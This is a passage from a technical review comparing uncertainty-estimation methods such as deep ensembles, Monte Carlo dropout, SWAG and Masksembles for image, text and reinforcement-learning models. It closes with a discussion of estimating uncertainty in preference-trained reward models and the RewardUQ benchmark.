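Gustafsson and colleagues used the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE), which compares the ranking of predictions by estimated uncertainty with their ranking by actual error. AUSE is zero if the two rankings match, even when every uncertainty is far too small, so they also measured calibration. For classification they used expected calibration error (ECE). For regression they built prediction intervals at 100 confidence levels and averaged the gap between each level and the share of true values inside the interval.

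Ensembles had a better AUSE than dropout on both tasks. In distance estimation, adding members improved the ensembles' calibration, while adding passes made dropout's calibration worse. In pixel labelling, both methods became better calibrated, but ensembles improved faster. Their ECE fell sharply and then levelled off as they went from overconfident to slightly underconfident, whereas dropout stopped improving while still overconfident.

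This is stronger evidence than a comparison at one ensemble size because it shows that dropout didn't just need more passes, at least up to the 16 or 32 that Gustafsson and colleagues tried. But they used a fixed drop rate of 0.5 in a few chosen layers, and they accept that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

### Calibration as corruption grows

Seligmann and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, including ensembles of SWAG and dropout networks. They also introduced a signed version of ECE that doesn't take the absolute value of the gap in each bin:

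signed error = Σ (|B|/n) × [accuracy(B) − confidence(B)]

Here |B| is the number of predictions in bin B and n is the total. The positive and negative gaps can cancel, so the sum is overall accuracy minus average confidence. A negative value means the model is overconfident on the whole.

The table shows their results for a 20-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. "Worst" refers to the most severely corrupted images.

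| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, worst | Signed error, clean | Signed error, worst | NLL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | 68.9% | −0.045 | −0.217 | 1.49 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 62.9% | +0.007 | −0.141 | 1.31 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 69.0% | −0.040 | −0.203 | 1.43 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | +0.042 | −0.012 | 0.93 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | +0.003 | −0.075 | 0.94 |
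| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 72.8% | +0.099 | +0.082 | 0.84 |

On the worst images, the single network was right 69 per cent of the time with an average confidence of about 91 per cent. The deep ensemble's confidence fell to about 81 per cent, much closer to its accuracy of 73 per cent. Dropout was well calibrated on clean images but less so under shift, where it was also less accurate than the single network.

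SWAG had the smallest calibration error on the most corrupted images, partly because it started out underconfident. Corruption lowered its accuracy faster than its confidence, so the two happened to match near the highest level of corruption. At milder levels, SWAG was less well calibrated than the ensemble. Its NLL on the most corrupted images still matched the ensemble's, even though SWAG needs only one training run. The older conclusion that ensembles are best under shift therefore holds here for accuracy, but not for every measure of uncertainty.

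Seligmann and colleagues also compared the predictions with those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method of sampling from the Bayesian posterior that takes a great deal of computation. On CIFAR-10, dropout and SWAG both came closer to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than the deep ensemble did, whereas Gustafsson and colleagues had found that ensembles came closer than dropout on two toy problems.

However, being closer to the posterior did not make the predictions better. On the worst images, the Monte Carlo reference was only 59 per cent accurate, ten percentage points below an ordinary network. Other researchers have questioned whether those reference samples represent the true posterior.

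### Fine-tuned image networks

Added noise and blur may not resemble the changes that occur in practice. Seligmann and colleagues therefore also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. In three of its image tasks, networks identify animals in photographs from new camera locations, classify land use in satellite images from later years, and recognise the genetic treatment given to cells in new laboratory batches.

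The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. Each ensemble had five members, which started from the same pretrained weights and initially differed only in their random last layers. The sampling methods made ten predictions per input. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE on the shifted data.

| Method | Animals | Land use | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% / 0.140 | 51.8% / 0.353 | 8.3% / 0.262 |
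| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0% / 0.138 | 51.5% / 0.349 | 8.3% / 0.288 |
| SWAG | 73.3% / 0.117 | 52.0% / 0.327 | 8.6% / 0.301 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4% / 0.053 | 37.1% / 0.449 | 1.0% / 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble | 75.2% / 0.019 | 56.9% / 0.128 | 12.2% / 0.071 |
| MultiSWAG | 76.2% / 0.033 | 57.0% / 0.124 | 12.6% / 0.085 |

The deep ensemble was clearly more accurate than the methods built on one network. It also had a lower ECE than any of them on all three tasks, despite using half as many predictions as the sampling methods. Adding SWAG to the ensemble brought little benefit. All the accuracies on the cell task are low because it has 1,139 classes and used only half the available image channels.

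SWAG was well calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 but not on these tasks. On land use, its average confidence was still about 33 percentage points above its accuracy. Last-layer Laplace was even less consistent. It was well calibrated on the animals but lost almost 15 percentage points of accuracy on land use, and drawing more samples did not fix this.

These ensembles were evidently diverse enough to be useful even though their members started from the same pretrained network. The members trained all their layers for 12 to 90 epochs, so they had time to diverge. The results do not show how much better separately pretrained members would have done.

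### The deep ensemble equivalent

These tables still leave it unclear whether a gain in likelihood is large or small. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, expressed such gains as a number of independent networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well on familiar test data:

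DEE(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL of l independent networks ≥ CLL of the method with k predictions }

CLL, the calibrated log-likelihood, is the average log-probability of the true label after tuning the temperature. A higher CLL is better, and its negative is the NLL. Ashukha and colleagues measured CLL for whole numbers of networks and interpolated linearly between the results, so the DEE can be a fraction.

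On ImageNet, 50 snapshots of a ResNet-50 had a calibrated NLL of 0.830, compared with 0.935 for one network and 0.823 for five independently trained networks. By this measure, the snapshots were equivalent to 4.2 independent networks, but the user must store and run all 50 sets of weights.

The next table gives the DEE of several methods with 10 and 50 predictions. The CIFAR-100 network is a Wide-ResNet-28-10.

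| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 | CIFAR-100, 50 | ImageNet, 10 | ImageNet, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 4.2 | 16.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 4.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 4.2 | 5.7 | – | – |
| Variational inference | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.4 | 1.5 | – | – |

Dropout gained almost nothing from extra passes. On CIFAR-100, 100 passes performed only as well as a deep ensemble of 1.5 networks, a plateau that the variance formula for correlated members predicts. Adding snapshots continued to improve results on CIFAR-100, presumably because their long training cycles reached different solutions. On ImageNet the gains levelled off, which Ashukha and colleagues attribute to a poorly chosen learning rate schedule.

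The DEE is based on the number of predictions and doesn't account for the amount of training. With 100 snapshots on CIFAR-100, the DEE was 20. At 40 epochs per snapshot, the run took 4,000 epochs, compared with 6,000 for 20 ordinary networks at 300 epochs each. The snapshots saved a third of the training but needed five times as many predictions. Across the CIFAR experiments, methods that save checkpoints from one run typically needed between a half and a fifth of the ensemble's training epochs to match its performance, but up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction. Badly chosen settings could also eliminate the savings in training.

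The score also depends on how well the networks in the reference ensemble are trained. On CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots of the Wide-ResNet matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks had not trained for long enough. If so, the score overstates the value of the snapshots.

### Why the temperature comes first

Differences in temperature can reverse a ranking. Suppose a two-class model is right 90 per cent of the time but always reports 99.5 per cent confidence. Its NLL is

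−0.9 ln 0.995 − 0.1 ln 0.005 ≈ 0.53

A second model is right only 80 per cent of the time and always reports 80 per cent confidence. Its NLL is about 0.50, so it looks better than the first. Dividing the first model's raw outputs by a temperature of 2.4 takes almost no computation and lowers its confidence to 90 per cent and its NLL to 0.33. The second model is already at its best temperature, so the more accurate model now has the lower NLL.

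In experiments on CIFAR-10, dropout, variational inference and a Laplace approximation often seemed much better than a single network before calibration. After calibration, the single network came close to all three on every architecture except VGG, an older convolutional design. On CIFAR-100, tuning the temperature moved deep ensembles into first place for two architectures.

The temperature must be tuned on different examples from those used for scoring. Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, tuned the temperature on one half and computed the scores on the other, then swapped the halves. They did this for five random splits and averaged the results.

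They also warn against comparing models by how well each detects its own mistakes. Models make different mistakes, so each AUROC is measured on a different detection task. AUSE probably has a related weakness, since it compares each model with a ranking of that model's own errors. The AUROC for separating a fixed set of familiar images from a fixed set of unfamiliar ones does not have this problem.

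### What the equivalent leaves out

Calibrated log-likelihood is closely tied to accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95 in Ashukha and colleagues' experiments. It also depends only on the averaged prediction and is measured only on data similar to the training data. A high deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) score, which is based on calibrated log-likelihood, therefore does not show that the ensemble members disagree on the inputs where they should.

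Test-time augmentation runs a network on several random crops and reflections of the same image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, one network with 50 such variations reached a calibrated NLL of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten independently trained networks, each given one central crop. But the single network's predictions vary because its inputs differ, so their spread doesn't show how the predictions would change if the network were trained again.

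Augmentation also improved deep ensembles on ImageNet once they had ten members. Without temperature scaling, augmentation appeared to make the ensembles worse because the extreme crops disturbed their calibration.

### Recalibration and larger networks

Rahaman and Thiery (2021) question whether the deep ensemble should be the standard. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, they found that the ensemble's calibration advantage narrows once the individual members are calibrated, and that averaging their predictions can even make calibration worse.

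Averaging the predictions of calibrated members can produce an underconfident ensemble. Suppose two members of a two-class ensemble are each right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68 per cent of inputs, and when they agree they are right 0.64/0.68, or 94 per cent, of the time. If both always report 80 per cent confidence, each is calibrated, but their average is still 80 per cent when they agree, which is too low. The average would be calibrated if both always reported 94 per cent, although each member would then be overconfident by 14 percentage points. In both cases the average is one half when they disagree, which is correct.

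Averaging members' predictions improves calibration when the members are overconfident and can harm it otherwise. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests on clean CIFAR-10 images, combining several dropout networks raised accuracy from 92.7 to 94.1 per cent but also raised the expected calibration error from 0.008 to 0.031, because the combined predictions were underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery propose averaging the networks' predictions first and calibrating the average afterwards. When Ashukha and colleagues compared methods at their best temperatures, deep ensembles kept a clear advantage on in-distribution data. On ImageNet, ten networks had a calibrated NLL of 0.805, compared with 0.938 for one. So recalibration can remove much of the difference in ECE, but not the gain in likelihood.

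The second challenge comes from Abe and colleagues (2022), who conclude in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can give the same benefit as an ensemble. In their experiments, performance on shifted data largely followed performance on familiar data for both ensembles and single networks, and diversity among an ensemble's members added little to its uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar inputs.

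The ImageNet results in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* are consistent with this. A single larger ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate than an ensemble of standard ResNet-50s and much better calibrated. However, the comparison was not designed to match the two for compute, and recalibration might shrink the difference in ECE.

Ashukha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are some evidence against Abe and colleagues' claim. An ensemble of ten 110-layer ResNets had an error of 3.63 per cent, almost the same as the 3.70 per cent of a single, much larger Wide-ResNet. But the ensemble's probabilities were somewhat better, with a calibrated NLL of 0.112 compared with 0.125 for the Wide-ResNet. This is not a direct test of the claim, because the two designs differ in more than size and the comparison covers only images like those in the training set.

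A stronger reply to Abe and colleagues' objection is that a single network's probabilities, however large the network, cannot separate uncertainty due to unfamiliar inputs from uncertainty due to ambiguous ones. In Steger and colleagues' tests, disagreement among five networks distinguished unfamiliar images from ambiguous digits much better than the entropy of a single network's predictions did. The objection seems right for someone who needs only accurate probabilities on familiar data, but it is weaker for someone choosing which examples to label.

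A fair test would set the same limit for every method on the resource that matters, such as training compute or time per prediction, and use the best network each method can fit within it. The candidates should include one wide network and an ensemble of narrow ones, since the half-width ensembles in Havasi and colleagues' experiments were hard to beat. Researchers would tune every method with equal effort, without using the shifted or unfamiliar data. They would then calibrate the final averaged predictions on separate data and repeat the runs with new seeds. If the purpose is to measure epistemic uncertainty, they should score the disagreement among predictions as well as the average.

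### Pretrained transformers

The older ranking of methods fails most clearly for pretrained language models. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, to recognise toxic comments and to predict the star ratings of product reviews by new reviewers. The table's comment results are for the demographic group on which each method was least accurate, and its review results are for all the new reviewers. Each cell gives accuracy followed by ECE.

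| Method | Comments, worst group | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0% / 0.353 | 65.5% / 0.067 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32.6% / 0.417 | 65.7% / 0.020 |
| SWAG | 44.8% / 0.197 | 63.9% / 0.032 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 53.7% / 0.362 | 69.5% / 0.154 |
| Deep ensemble | 41.9% / 0.349 | 65.9% / 0.058 |

The ensembles, with four members for the comments and five for the reviews, performed little better than a single network. Variational inference, the worst method in Ovadia and colleagues' comparison, was the most accurate here but was badly overconfident. SWAG was best calibrated on the worst group of comments, but its ECE over all comments was 0.152, compared with 0.012 for the single network.

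Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the members started so close together that they converged to the same solution. The image networks also started from shared pretrained weights, so this can't be the whole explanation. The researchers argue that the training procedure isn't to blame, because the comment model received about as many updates as the animal model (84,000 and 97,000). But the comment model's learning rate was a third as large. With the optimiser they used, this limits how far the weights can move, so the members may have been less able to separate. Both text tasks used the same model, so the result may not apply to other transformers.

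Later work supports the idea that the shared start matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that language models disagree less when they separate late in training, and that LoRA adapters disagree even less. In tests on a fine-tuned language model, Akturk and colleagues (2026) found that adding a second LoRA member improved calibration much less than temperature scaling did. However, Mühlematter and colleagues substantially improved accuracy with LoRA ensembles of vision transformers, so ensembles of transformers can still be useful.

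In Zamyatin and colleagues' 2026 study of BatchEnsemble, the deep ensemble outperformed dropout on clean accuracy, calibration under corruption and the detection of unfamiliar images. This matches earlier results for convolutional networks trained from scratch.

### The methods side by side

The table below combines these comparisons with the results for individual methods in earlier sections. A question mark means none of the studies discussed fairly compares the method with a deep ensemble on that point. Resource use is given as a multiple of one network's, for K members or K predictions.

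| Method | Clean accuracy | Calibration under shift | OOD detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Best or close to it | Strong for image networks; no clear gain for DistilBERT | Usually better than one network | K for training, storage and prediction |
| Snapshots and fast geometric ensembling | Usually between one network and an ensemble | ? | ? | About 1 for training; K for storage and prediction |
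| SWAG | From one network's level to near an ensemble's | Good on corrupted CIFAR-10; poor on fine-tuned image networks | ? | 1 to 1.5 for training; R + 2 for storage; K for prediction |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Close to one network | Worse than an ensemble in most image tests | Worse than an ensemble | 1 for training and storage; K for prediction |
| Last-layer Laplace | Close to one network, with some failures | Inconsistent | Slightly worse than an ensemble in one small test | About 1 for training and storage; little extra for prediction |
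| Masksembles | Below an ensemble in independent tests | Close to an ensemble in the original tests only | Usually worse than an ensemble | About 1 for training and storage at fixed size; K for prediction |
| BatchEnsemble | Varies with network size | Between one network and an ensemble | Close to one network in one test | Up to K for training; just over 1 for storage; up to K for prediction |
| MIMO | Close to an ensemble in wide networks | Close on CIFAR-100; no gain on ImageNet | ? | Up to about K for training; about 1 for storage and prediction |
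| Packed-Ensembles | Close to an ensemble in large networks | ? | Often matches an ensemble | About 1, depending on width |
| Separate heads | Below a fully trained network in one transformer test | ? | Better than an ensemble in one small test | About 1 |
| LoRA ensemble | Above a fully fine-tuned ensemble in two image tests | ? | ? | K fine-tuning runs; just over 1 for storage; about K for prediction |

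## Estimating uncertainty in reward models

Reward models usually learn from people's judgments of which of two examples is better, because few people could consistently score the quality of an essay or a robot's walk. Unlike a classifier's labels, which give the right output for every input, these comparisons leave part of each score undetermined. This can make the members of an ensemble appear to disagree when they don't.

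### Scores from comparisons

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to lower the average of −ln σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ is the reward of the response that the person chose and r⁻ is the reward of the other. In control tasks, such as teaching a simulated robot to run, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments. The network gives a reward to each step, and a segment's score is the sum of these rewards.

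In this model, each response has a single true reward, and all the noise is in the person's choice. The spread of the ensemble members' rewards therefore reflects only epistemic uncertainty, as *RewardUQ* points out. Some researchers instead treat the reward itself as noisy and train the network to output a mean and a variance.

### The arbitrary constant

Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding the same number to all of a member's rewards changes neither its preferences nor its training loss. Two members can agree completely about which response is better, and by how much, yet give very different scores:

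| | Reward of A | Reward of B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 3.54 | 3.54 | 0 |

Both members give A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 3.54, but this comes entirely from the offset of 5. If the second member had instead given A a reward of 6 and B a reward of 7, the members would disagree about which response is better, and the differences between A's and B's rewards would be 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1.41.

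Training on comparisons doesn't remove the offset. If the network's last step adds a bias to the score, the gradient for that bias is zero, because changing it shifts both rewards equally. Without a penalty, the bias stays at its starting value. Untrained biases add the same spread to every input, so that spread doesn't help identify unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example of separate heads, a weight that kept its random starting value was useful because it made the heads disagree only on unfamiliar features.

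The offset can also differ between prompts. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding any function of the prompt to a member's rewards doesn't change the loss. An offset that varies by prompt is worse than a fixed one because it can change which inputs look most uncertain.

The simplest remedy is to measure the spread of the differences, which cancels both kinds of offset. With dropout, this requires scoring both responses under the same mask. Differences are enough for choosing which comparisons to label, but training a policy usually requires a score for one response at a time. One can then subtract each member's reward for a reference response to the same prompt, or centre the rewards during training. *RewardUQ* does the second by adding a penalty to each member's loss:

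(γ/n) Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)²

The sum runs over the n training pairs, and γ sets the penalty's strength. In the table's example, both members can reduce the penalty to zero without changing their preferences by giving A a reward of 0.5 and B a reward of −0.5, which removes the false spread. But the penalty applies only to the training pairs, so offsets may return on new prompts.

*RewardUQ* describes centring as a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. However, its search for the best settings for ensembles of small heads ended with no centring penalty for three of the ten base models. The offsets are probably not always large enough to matter.

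### Choosing which comparisons to label

People's time is expensive, so it would help to ask them only about the comparisons from which the reward model would learn most. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can be used to choose those comparisons. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested whether ensembles or dropout choose them better.

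They started with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour and a few labelled pairs of segments. In each round, they looked for the most informative unlabelled pair, added its label and trained the reward network further. Finally, they used the learned rewards to train a policy on the recordings. The ensemble had seven small networks with different random seeds, so it was a full deep ensemble. The alternative was a single network with dropout in its last layer, usually sampled 30 times.

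They tried two measures of how informative a pair would be. The first is q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of ensemble members that prefer the first segment. It is highest when the vote is evenly split. The second is information gain, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. Neither depends on the constant offset when the segments are equally long.

The two measures can rank pairs differently. Suppose two members give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 that the first segment is preferred. The vote is split, so the first score is at its maximum of 0.25, but the mutual information is only 0.02 nats. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.55, both members vote for the first segment, so the first score is zero, but the mutual information is 0.12 nats.

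Shin and colleagues first checked whether their test tasks required a learned reward. On many standard benchmarks, replacing every reward with zero or a constant hardly affected the trained policy, because the algorithms largely copied the recorded behaviour. The team therefore focused on five tasks where such replacements noticeably hurt performance. In the table, a policy trained with the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. All values are averages over three seeds, and a program with access to the true reward supplied the labels.

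| Task | Random pairs | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen robot | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

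The ensemble did better than dropout on every task with either measure. Dropout was usually worse than choosing pairs at random, and did better only once, when votes were used to choose pairs in the small maze. In Shin and colleagues' table, choosing by ensemble votes did worse than random choice for merging traffic, although they say it did better on all five tasks.

With only three seeds, the averages are also unstable. When Shin and colleagues used a mean that gives less weight to extreme runs, the kitchen score for dropout with information gain rose from 65.4 to 125.7, above the ensemble's 102.8. They also report that dropout did better than the ensemble with a second policy-learning algorithm, but those results were erratic. With selection by votes, dropout scored 102.3 in the small maze, compared with 54.8 for the ensemble, but only 1.6 in the medium maze, compared with 33.1.

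Policy scores are an indirect test of uncertainty because they also depend on how well the policy learns from the reward. A more direct test is how often the reward network predicts the right preference on new pairs. Shin and colleagues found that this accuracy barely improved after the fifth round when pairs were chosen at random, but kept improving with every active method, including dropout. So the pairs chosen using dropout seem to have helped the reward network learn, even where the final policy was poor.

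When the pairs were chosen by votes, one robot scored 1,024.5 with an ensemble of three networks, 1,116.1 with seven, and 1,099.8 with 14. But a constant reward had worked as well as the true one on this task, so the differences may have little to do with the choice of pairs.

Shin and colleagues also ran a small study in which six people each labelled 100 pairs for the medium maze. Using ensemble votes to choose 15 pairs from one person's labels did slightly worse than choosing them at random. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels, the ensemble did better. They suggest that active selection needs a large pool of pairs to choose from.

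Another approach is to put a probability distribution over the last layer only. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown et al., 2020) does this for Atari video games with a method called Bayesian REX. The method learns a compact set of features, freezes them, and then samples the linear weights that turn features into rewards. Because the features are computed only once, it can sample 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes on a laptop. Like other last-layer methods, it doesn't capture uncertainty about the features themselves.

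### Masksembles in reward networks

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl et al., 2025) used Masksembles to get several reward predictions from one network. To test whether other kinds of feedback could match comparisons, it simulated six kinds, including ratings from 1 to 10, demonstrations and corrections, and trained a separate reward network on each.

Every network had six layers with 256 hidden units, and four masks with a scale of S = 1.8 after each fully connected layer. By the formulas in the earlier section on Masksembles, any two members share about 56 per cent of their units in a masked layer and about 31 per cent of their weights between two such layers. The overlap is about 0.38.

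Metz and colleagues write that Masksembles needs less training and fewer parameters than a true ensemble of reward models and performs comparably in many cases. They cite Durasov and colleagues and an earlier paper on policy networks for this, but report no test of their own against a full ensemble. In a preliminary experiment with a simulated running robot, they compared reward ensembles with single networks. The ensembles greatly improved the trained agent when the feedback consisted of comparisons or descriptions, but made it worse with ratings, demonstrations or corrections.

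They also used the spread to combine the six reward functions, giving each function's prediction more weight when the members of its network agreed. On the running robot, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. On a walking robot, it was no better than the average type, and they suggest that poorly calibrated uncertainty may be one reason.

The arbitrary constant may be another factor. Unlike ratings, comparisons between equally long segments don't fix the level of the reward. Part of the spread in a network trained on comparisons could therefore come from this constant, which would lower the network's weight in the combination for no good reason. Metz and colleagues don't test this.

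### Masksembles in policy and value networks

In the earlier paper, *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) tested whether an agent can recognise situations unlike those it was trained on. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a policy network to choose actions and a value network to predict the total future reward from the current state.

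The researchers compared Masksembles, Monte Carlo dropout, DropConnect and ensembles, each with four members or passes. They measured uncertainty mainly by the standard deviation of the value predictions and the average standard deviation of the policy's outputs. The agents controlled four simulated robots and played four Atari games. To create unfamiliar states, the researchers changed gravity, friction or the robots' body dimensions, and for the games they used scenes from advanced levels that the agents had never reached.

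Each cell below gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar states from the spread of the value predictions, followed by the agent's reward as a percentage of an ordinary PPO agent's.

| Task | Masksembles | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 0.76 / 87% | 0.40 / 66% | 0.74 / 23% |
| Ant (robot) | 0.82 / 94% | 0.31 / 48% | 0.17 / 19% |
| Walker2d (robot) | 0.76 / 79% | 0.40 / 22% | 0.97 / 4% |
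| Swimmer (robot) | 0.88 / 85% | 0.87 / 44% | 0.93 / 15% |
| Seaquest (game) | 0.82 / 90% | 0.81 / 88% | 0.51 / 3% |
| Ms. Pac-Man (game) | 0.73 / 77% | 0.93 / 90% | 0.59 / 9% |
| Berzerk (game) | 0.78 / 111% | 0.57 / 96% | 0.51 / 44% |
| Space Invaders (game) | 0.58 / 68% | 0.58 / 82% | 0.49 / 31% |

Masksembles detected unfamiliar states most consistently, with an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.61 for both dropout and the ensemble. But the ensemble agents had hardly learned their tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how Masksembles compares with a working ensemble. The ensemble's AUROC of 0.97 on Walker2d is also weak evidence. Bykovets and colleagues explain that its policy had collapsed and visited so few different states that unfamiliar ones were easy to detect.

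They trace the ensembles' failure to PPO, which is designed to learn from an agent's own recent actions. Each of the four networks in an ensemble learned from a shared store of experience, three quarters of which came from the other networks. Masksembles used the same arrangement but suffered less, probably because its members share many weights and behave more alike.

Training the four networks separately did not solve the problem. Each network got a quarter of the experience, to keep the total equal. On Swimmer, the separate networks earned an average reward of 171 alone, but their combined actions earned only 0.4, presumably because they had learned incompatible ways of swimming. On four tasks, the AUROC from their value predictions was between 0.16 and 0.34, so the networks usually disagreed more about familiar states than unfamiliar ones. Two value networks can disagree and both be right,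 because each predicts the future reward of its own policy.

The comparison with dropout is also closer than the averages suggest. In the four games, where dropout and Masksembles agents earned similar rewards, their average AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.73, respectively. Masksembles' advantage comes from the robots, where the dropout agents were much weaker. Each agent's familiar states come from its own behaviour, so agents of different quality faced different detection tasks. On HalfCheetah, Masksembles also had wider layers than the other methods.

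Bykovets and colleagues then tried 190 combinations of settings for each method on each robot, using random noise to create unfamiliar inputs. Masksembles had the most combinations that gave both high reward and good detection of these inputs. This is reasonable evidence that Masksembles is easier to use with PPO than the alternatives.

Metz and colleagues cite two papers on Masksembles. The first is weak evidence for using them in reward networks, because a reward network usually learns from a fixed set of labels, which avoids the difficulty that made full ensembles fail in that paper. The second tested image classifiers, and later tests by other researchers didn't confirm its finding that Masksembles matched a full ensemble. This work doesn't test whether they match one in a reward network.

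### Language reward models

A reward model for text usually starts as a pretrained language model with a new output layer that returns a score. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles of such models. Each member started from the same pretrained model but had a different random last layer and trained on a different random resample of the comparisons.

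The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's ensemble were well calibrated, but the disagreement between its members was only weakly related to its errors. Using that disagreement to choose new comparisons worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, and suggest that pretraining several may be necessary. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' later results support this. The shared start may also explain why Gleave and Irving's results differ from those of Shin and colleagues, whose small networks started from separate random weights.

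*RewardUQ* compares four newer ways to estimate the uncertainty of a language reward model:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on a fixed backbone | 32 billion weights |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 masks before the last layer of a fine-tuned model | 4 billion |
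| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian over the weights of one head on a fixed backbone | 32 billion |

The dropout method fine-tunes the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward network, and derives a response's reward from how much fine-tuning raises the response's probability. The Bayesian head uses the last-layer Laplace method described earlier.

All four return a reward r and an uncertainty u for each response, which give a confidence interval from r − βu to r + βu. The upper bound on the probability that response A beats response B is calculated from the top of A's interval and the bottom of B's, and the lower bound from the bottom of A's and the top of B's.

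This construction adds the uncertainties of the two rewards instead of measuring the uncertainty of their difference, so any remaining offset widens the bounds. In the two-member example above, β = 2 gives bounds close to 0 and 1, although both members predict a probability of 0.73.

The Bayesian head has a similar problem. If z is the backbone's list of features for a response, its uncertainty is

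u² = zᵀH⁻¹z, where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum contains only differences between the features of the two responses in each training pair. A feature that always equals 1 cancels, so adding comparisons can't reduce the uncertainty about its weight. With λ = 0.01, this feature would add 100 to u² for every response but nothing to the variance of the difference between two responses' rewards. Measuring the uncertainty of that difference directly would avoid this problem.

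### How *RewardUQ* scores the methods

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap, and as true if the response that people preferred has the higher reward. The win rate is the share of true predictions. The confident true (CT) and confident false (CF) rates are the shares of all predictions that are confident and right, or confident and wrong. With w for the win rate, *RewardUQ* combines the three into a ranking score:

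score = CT / [w + α(1 − w)] − CF / [(1 − w) + αw]

At α = 0, the score compares how often the model is confident when right and when wrong, without accounting for the win rate itself. At α = 1, the score is CT − CF. The experiments use α = 0.2 as a compromise.

The score still rewards accuracy heavily. A model with no uncertainty estimate would have intervals of zero width, so all its predictions would count as confident. It would score 0.40 with a win rate of 80 per cent and 0.62 with a win rate of 90 per cent. A model with a win rate of 80 per cent that is confident in 70 per cent of its correct predictions and 20 per cent of its wrong ones would score 0.56. It would therefore rank below the model with a win rate of 90 per cent, even though that model's intervals contain no information.

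*RewardUQ* also measures calibration, using the usual ECE for the predicted preferences and a new expected bound calibration error (EBCE) for the bounds. Within each bin of predictions, EBCE penalises an upper bound below the observed frequency or a lower bound above it. It does not penalise width, so bounds of 0 and 1 on every prediction would get a perfect score.

### What mattered most

The researchers tuned every method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and also trained on two other sets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a standard benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Each model started from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a version of Qwen 3 already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons.

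The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but did worse than the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with a fixed backbone did much better when they started from Skywork. With the general Qwen models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt the features to the task. Larger models generally scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. *RewardUQ* attributes the shrinking gains to overconfidence, because the rate of confident errors fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct predictions rose.

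The methods differed less clearly in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04 for all of them, although the head ensemble's EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model.

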